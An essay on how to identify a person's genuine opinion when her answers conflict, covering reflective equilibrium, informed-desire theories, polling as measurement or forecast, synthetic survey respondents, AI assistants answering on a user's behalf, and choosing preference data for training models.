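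Four people changed their minds about what mattered while explaining their views. One had said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant shouldn't count, but then used them as a sign of quality of life. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, two others changed their view of whether having dependents should count. Six people expressed uncertainty about their judgments, and some said more information might change their decision.

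The reasons also revealed distinctions that a few choices might not have shown. For example, one person cared whether a patient had any dependents but not whether there were one or two. A computer model that added the same number of points for each dependent would misrepresent that view, even if it predicted most of the person's choices.

The main objection is that people may confabulate their reasons, since choice blindness experiments show that people can defend answers they never gave. Giving reasons may also create an opinion instead of revealing one. Keswani and colleagues interviewed each person only once, so we don't know whether the revised views lasted.

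But a reason can be useful even if it didn't cause the original opinion. If the woman thinks about clean air and decides it is a good reason for the charge, she can adopt it as her reason from then on. We can test whether she has by asking what she would think if the charge didn't improve the air.

### Principles and particular cases

A person's principles can guide decisions about cases they were never asked about. Principles are also less likely to depend on details such as the word "charge". But people often accept a principle and reject what follows from it. In a 1960 study, James Prothro and Charles Grigg found that almost everyone they surveyed in two American cities endorsed general democratic principles, but many rejected specific applications, such as letting a communist make a speech.

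In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls described a way to deal with such conflicts. A person starts with her considered judgments, the ones she makes calmly, confidently and without a personal stake in the outcome. She then looks for principles that explain them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she revises whichever seems less convincing, and continues until her principles and judgments fit together. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium.

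The woman believes that people should pay for the pollution they cause. She also thinks it would be unfair to charge a nurse who has no other way to get to a night shift. She could abandon her judgment about the nurse, or she could change her principle to "people should pay for the pollution they could reasonably avoid". The revised principle supports a charge with an exemption for night workers. It also affects other cases, such as people in remote villages who depend on their cars, and she might revise it again after considering them.

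(Because she works nights herself, she should also check whether self-interest explains her judgment. She could ask whether she would want the same exemption for a night-time delivery driver in another city.)

One objection is that someone who starts with prejudices may only end up with more consistent ones. Rawls replied by distinguishing narrow reflective equilibrium from a wide version, in which the person also considers rival principles and the best arguments for them. Considering these makes a prejudice harder to protect but doesn't guarantee that the person will give it up. Rawls also left open whether different people would reach the same equilibrium.

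### What a fully informed person would want

Other philosophers define what is good for someone by what she would want if she knew more. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed testing a desire by having the person repeatedly and vividly think about the relevant facts, and he called the desire rational if it survived. For example, a man might lose his desire for a prestigious career after fully taking in that he wanted it only to impress his father.

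In Peter Railton's 1986 version, what is good for a person is what she would want for her actual self if she were fully informed. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and wants milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so on Railton's account clear fluids are good for him, whatever he says he wants.

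These accounts explain how a sincere and stable answer can still be a mistake. But they work best when a person's goal is clear and she is only wrong about how to achieve it. Lonnie wants to feel better, and there is a fact about which drink would help. The woman, by contrast, has to weigh cleaner air against the cost to drivers, and information alone may not settle how much each should count.

Full information may also not lead to a single answer. In the 1990s, David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued that nobody could take in everything relevant from one neutral point of view. Experience changes people, so what someone learns first can affect how she reacts to what comes next. If the woman first spends a month with a family whose child has asthma, she may see drivers' complaints as selfish. If she first spends a month with night workers, she may see the charge as a burden on people with no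 choice.

Defenders can reply that different routes may still lead to the same conclusion. If she would support the charge whichever month came first, we can reasonably say that her informed opinion is "yes". If her answer depends on the order, information could lead her to either answer.

### Measurements and forecasts

In *Frontiers in Making up People*, Recht (2026) asks whether polls are measurements or forecasts. A forecast predicts a definite future outcome, such as the number of ballots cast for a candidate. A measurement quantifies something that already exists. Recht thinks the share of people who would vote for a candidate today is much less real than the eventual count.

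For a forecast, we can try every facet and keep whichever predicts best. It doesn't matter whether the woman's opinion is "really" her average answer or her principle. Recht notes that a forecaster may not need to talk to people, since many experts think facts such as economic growth and presidential approval predict elections well.

We have to decide which facet of an opinion we want to measure before we can say whether we measured it correctly. Recht argues that language models are excellent at prediction, and that the academic disagreements about synthetic respondents are about measurement and what the results mean. But a survey answer can also be the target of a prediction, and a model might predict the answer very well even if the answer was a poor measure of the person's opinion.

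### Predicting her vote

Suppose the city will hold a referendum on the charge next month, and we want to predict how the woman will vote. The most useful facet is how she usually answers a question worded like the ballot. We should forecast an 80% chance that she will vote yes if the ballot says "charge", and a 30% chance if it says "tax". Today's "no" shouldn't change the forecast much, because we already knew that she says no to the "charge" wording on two days in ten.

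We also need to know whether she will vote, which her past behaviour predicts better than her opinions do. If we estimate from records that she has a 60% chance of voting, and the ballot uses the word "charge", there is a 48% chance that she will vote yes, a 12% chance that she will vote no and a 40% chance that she won't vote.

Her considered answer is probably a worse guide, because most voters don't spend a weekend discussing a referendum with experts. It could still help if the campaign focuses on night workers and the proposal doesn't exempt them, since she supported it only with that exemption.

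Some forecasters would rely mainly on her party or on conditions in the city, which is fine in principle if their forecasts are more accurate. The Dallas results also show the risk of relying only on policy opinions, because participants voted differently from the control group even though their policy opinions no longer clearly differed. The forecast should express the conflict in her record as a probability, and another phone call would add little unless something had changed.

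### Standing in for her in a survey

If a company wants a synthetic respondent to take the woman's place in Tuesday's survey, the target is the answer she would give that day, to that exact wording and after the same earlier questions. The model should output yes to a "charge" about 80% of the time, even though always outputting yes would match her answers more often.

A model of a survey respondent should reproduce even her mistakes if the purpose is to predict the survey's results. If she tends to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out, so should the model. But a perfect copy of a bad survey has the same faults, so a researcher who wants to measure public opinion should improve the questions first, or at least report the results for both wordings and the gap between them.

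*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested simulations of what people would think after deliberation against a 2017 deliberative poll on whether South Korea should finish building two nuclear reactors. Among real participants who chose a side, 57.0% wanted to resume construction at the start and 59.2% did at the end.

Support among the simulated participants, which the researchers built from real people's survey records, started between 28.7% and 69.5%, depending on the version. After three rounds of debate, it was between 30.6% and 49.1%, so every version ended with a majority on the opposite side from the real panel's. Debate also didn't consistently bring the simulated participants closer to the real panel than having each one reason alone.

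A company can still use synthetic respondents without simulating deliberation, but it should describe their answers as predictions of what people would say in a survey. If the client wants to know what the woman would think after learning more, somebody has to give her the information and ask her.

### Answering on her behalf

Now suppose an AI assistant handles the woman's email, and the council writes to ask whether she supports the charge. The assistant would be speaking for her, and other people could hold her to what it said. The best answer is therefore the position she would stand by after seeing her own record. At the moment, that seems to be support for a charge that exempts night workers.

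She hasn't authorised the assistant to guess, so an accurate prediction isn't enough. If it answers "yes" because she usually does, it will contradict what she would have said that day one time in five. Whether it should ask her depends partly on how much trouble a wrong answer would cause compared with an interruption. At that error rate, asking is worthwhile if the wrong answer would be more than five times as much trouble. That is probably true of a formal reply to the council, but probably not of a colleague's question about where to have lunch.

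If the assistant only asked whether she supports the charge, she would just repeat today's "no", so it should show her how her answers conflict. It could say that she told a pollster "no" this morning, has usually said "yes", and supported the charge last month provided night workers were exempt. She can then choose one of these positions, say she is undecided, or decline to answer.

Some people would prefer their assistant to rely on their past behaviour. In the second part of the ASPECT study, participants compared three replies to each of ten workplace situations. They ranked the reply based on their messages first 42.5% of the time, a generic reply first 32.5% of the time, and a reply based on their self-ratings first 25.0% of the time. The message-based replies also drew on excerpts from the messages, so their advantage may not have come from better ratings.

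Nine of the 20 participants strongly preferred the replies based on their messages, two strongly preferred those based on their self-ratings and nine had mixed or weak preferences. One participant compared a poorly personalised reply to a mask moulded badly to the face, which is more uncomfortable than a generic mask. Because preferences varied so much, an assistant should let people choose which version of themselves it represents, and a person might want different versions for work and for friends.

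The assistant may also have reason not to ask every time. One participant Keswani and colleagues interviewed liked the idea of a computer deciding who should get a kidney, because they wouldn't feel guilty about the result. But most of the 20 participants wanted significant human oversight of AI in such decisions. Handing over a decision is itself a choice, so the assistant should get the woman's permission before it makes decisions for her.

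### Choosing what values to train a model on

The woman's record could also be used to train a model that advises many people about transport policy. The model would learn to oppose the charge from her answer today, but to support it from her usual answer to the "charge" wording. From her principle, applied strictly, it would learn to support charging everyone who pollutes, including night workers.

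For this task, her considered judgments should count most, along with the principles she still holds after checking them against those judgments. The model will have to answer questions that nobody asked her, so it needs her reasons for favouring the charge as well as the fact that she favours it. It will also influence other people, which makes it more important to leave out answers she gave in haste or would take back on reflection.

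The kidney interviews show how training a model on choices alone could go wrong. A participant who at first dismissed working hours and later relied on them would supply contradictory examples. A model trained on all of them might give working hours half the weight, which might match neither of the participant's views. Keswani and colleagues argue that a good model should capture people's considered rules and leave out the noise in how they apply them.

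Companies that train chatbots often use quick choices between two replies because these are cheap to collect in large numbers. One defense of this approach is that individual slips tend to cancel out, and that philosophers' ideal judgments are too expensive to collect or too uncertain to use. This argument is reasonable when the task is to choose the clearer of two replies, but weaker for moral questions, where many annotators may share a bias or make the same quick judgment, which they would revise after an hour's thought.

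Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton object more broadly in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences leave out much of what people value. People build preferences from their values and reasons, and a ranking of options doesn't record those reasons. Some values may also be impossible to put on a single scale. For example, the woman might think no exact number of minutes saved on the road would make up for one child's asthma attack, but also not think that preventing the attack always matters more.

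Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers instead align an AI system with standards suited to its role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. A system that summarises a public consultation for the council would have a duty to be accurate and impartial, even if the official who uses it would prefer a summary that supports the charge.

This proposal still faces the problem of conflicting answers. Someone has to find out which standards people would accept, and people's answers may depend on the question's wording, the information they have and who else is present. A deliberative poll could help, and *DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes using such polls as a benchmark for how language models should influence people's views. But a model's score on that benchmark would depend partly on the agenda and evidence the poll's organisers chose.

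People may still find it easier to agree on the assistant's role than on the charge. The woman's supporters and opponents on the council could all want an assistant that sets out the case for each side fairly. If people remain divided after further reflection, developers can train the model to explain what they disagree about, and to ask the user how much weight she gives to cleaner air and to the cost for drivers, instead of training it to pick a side.
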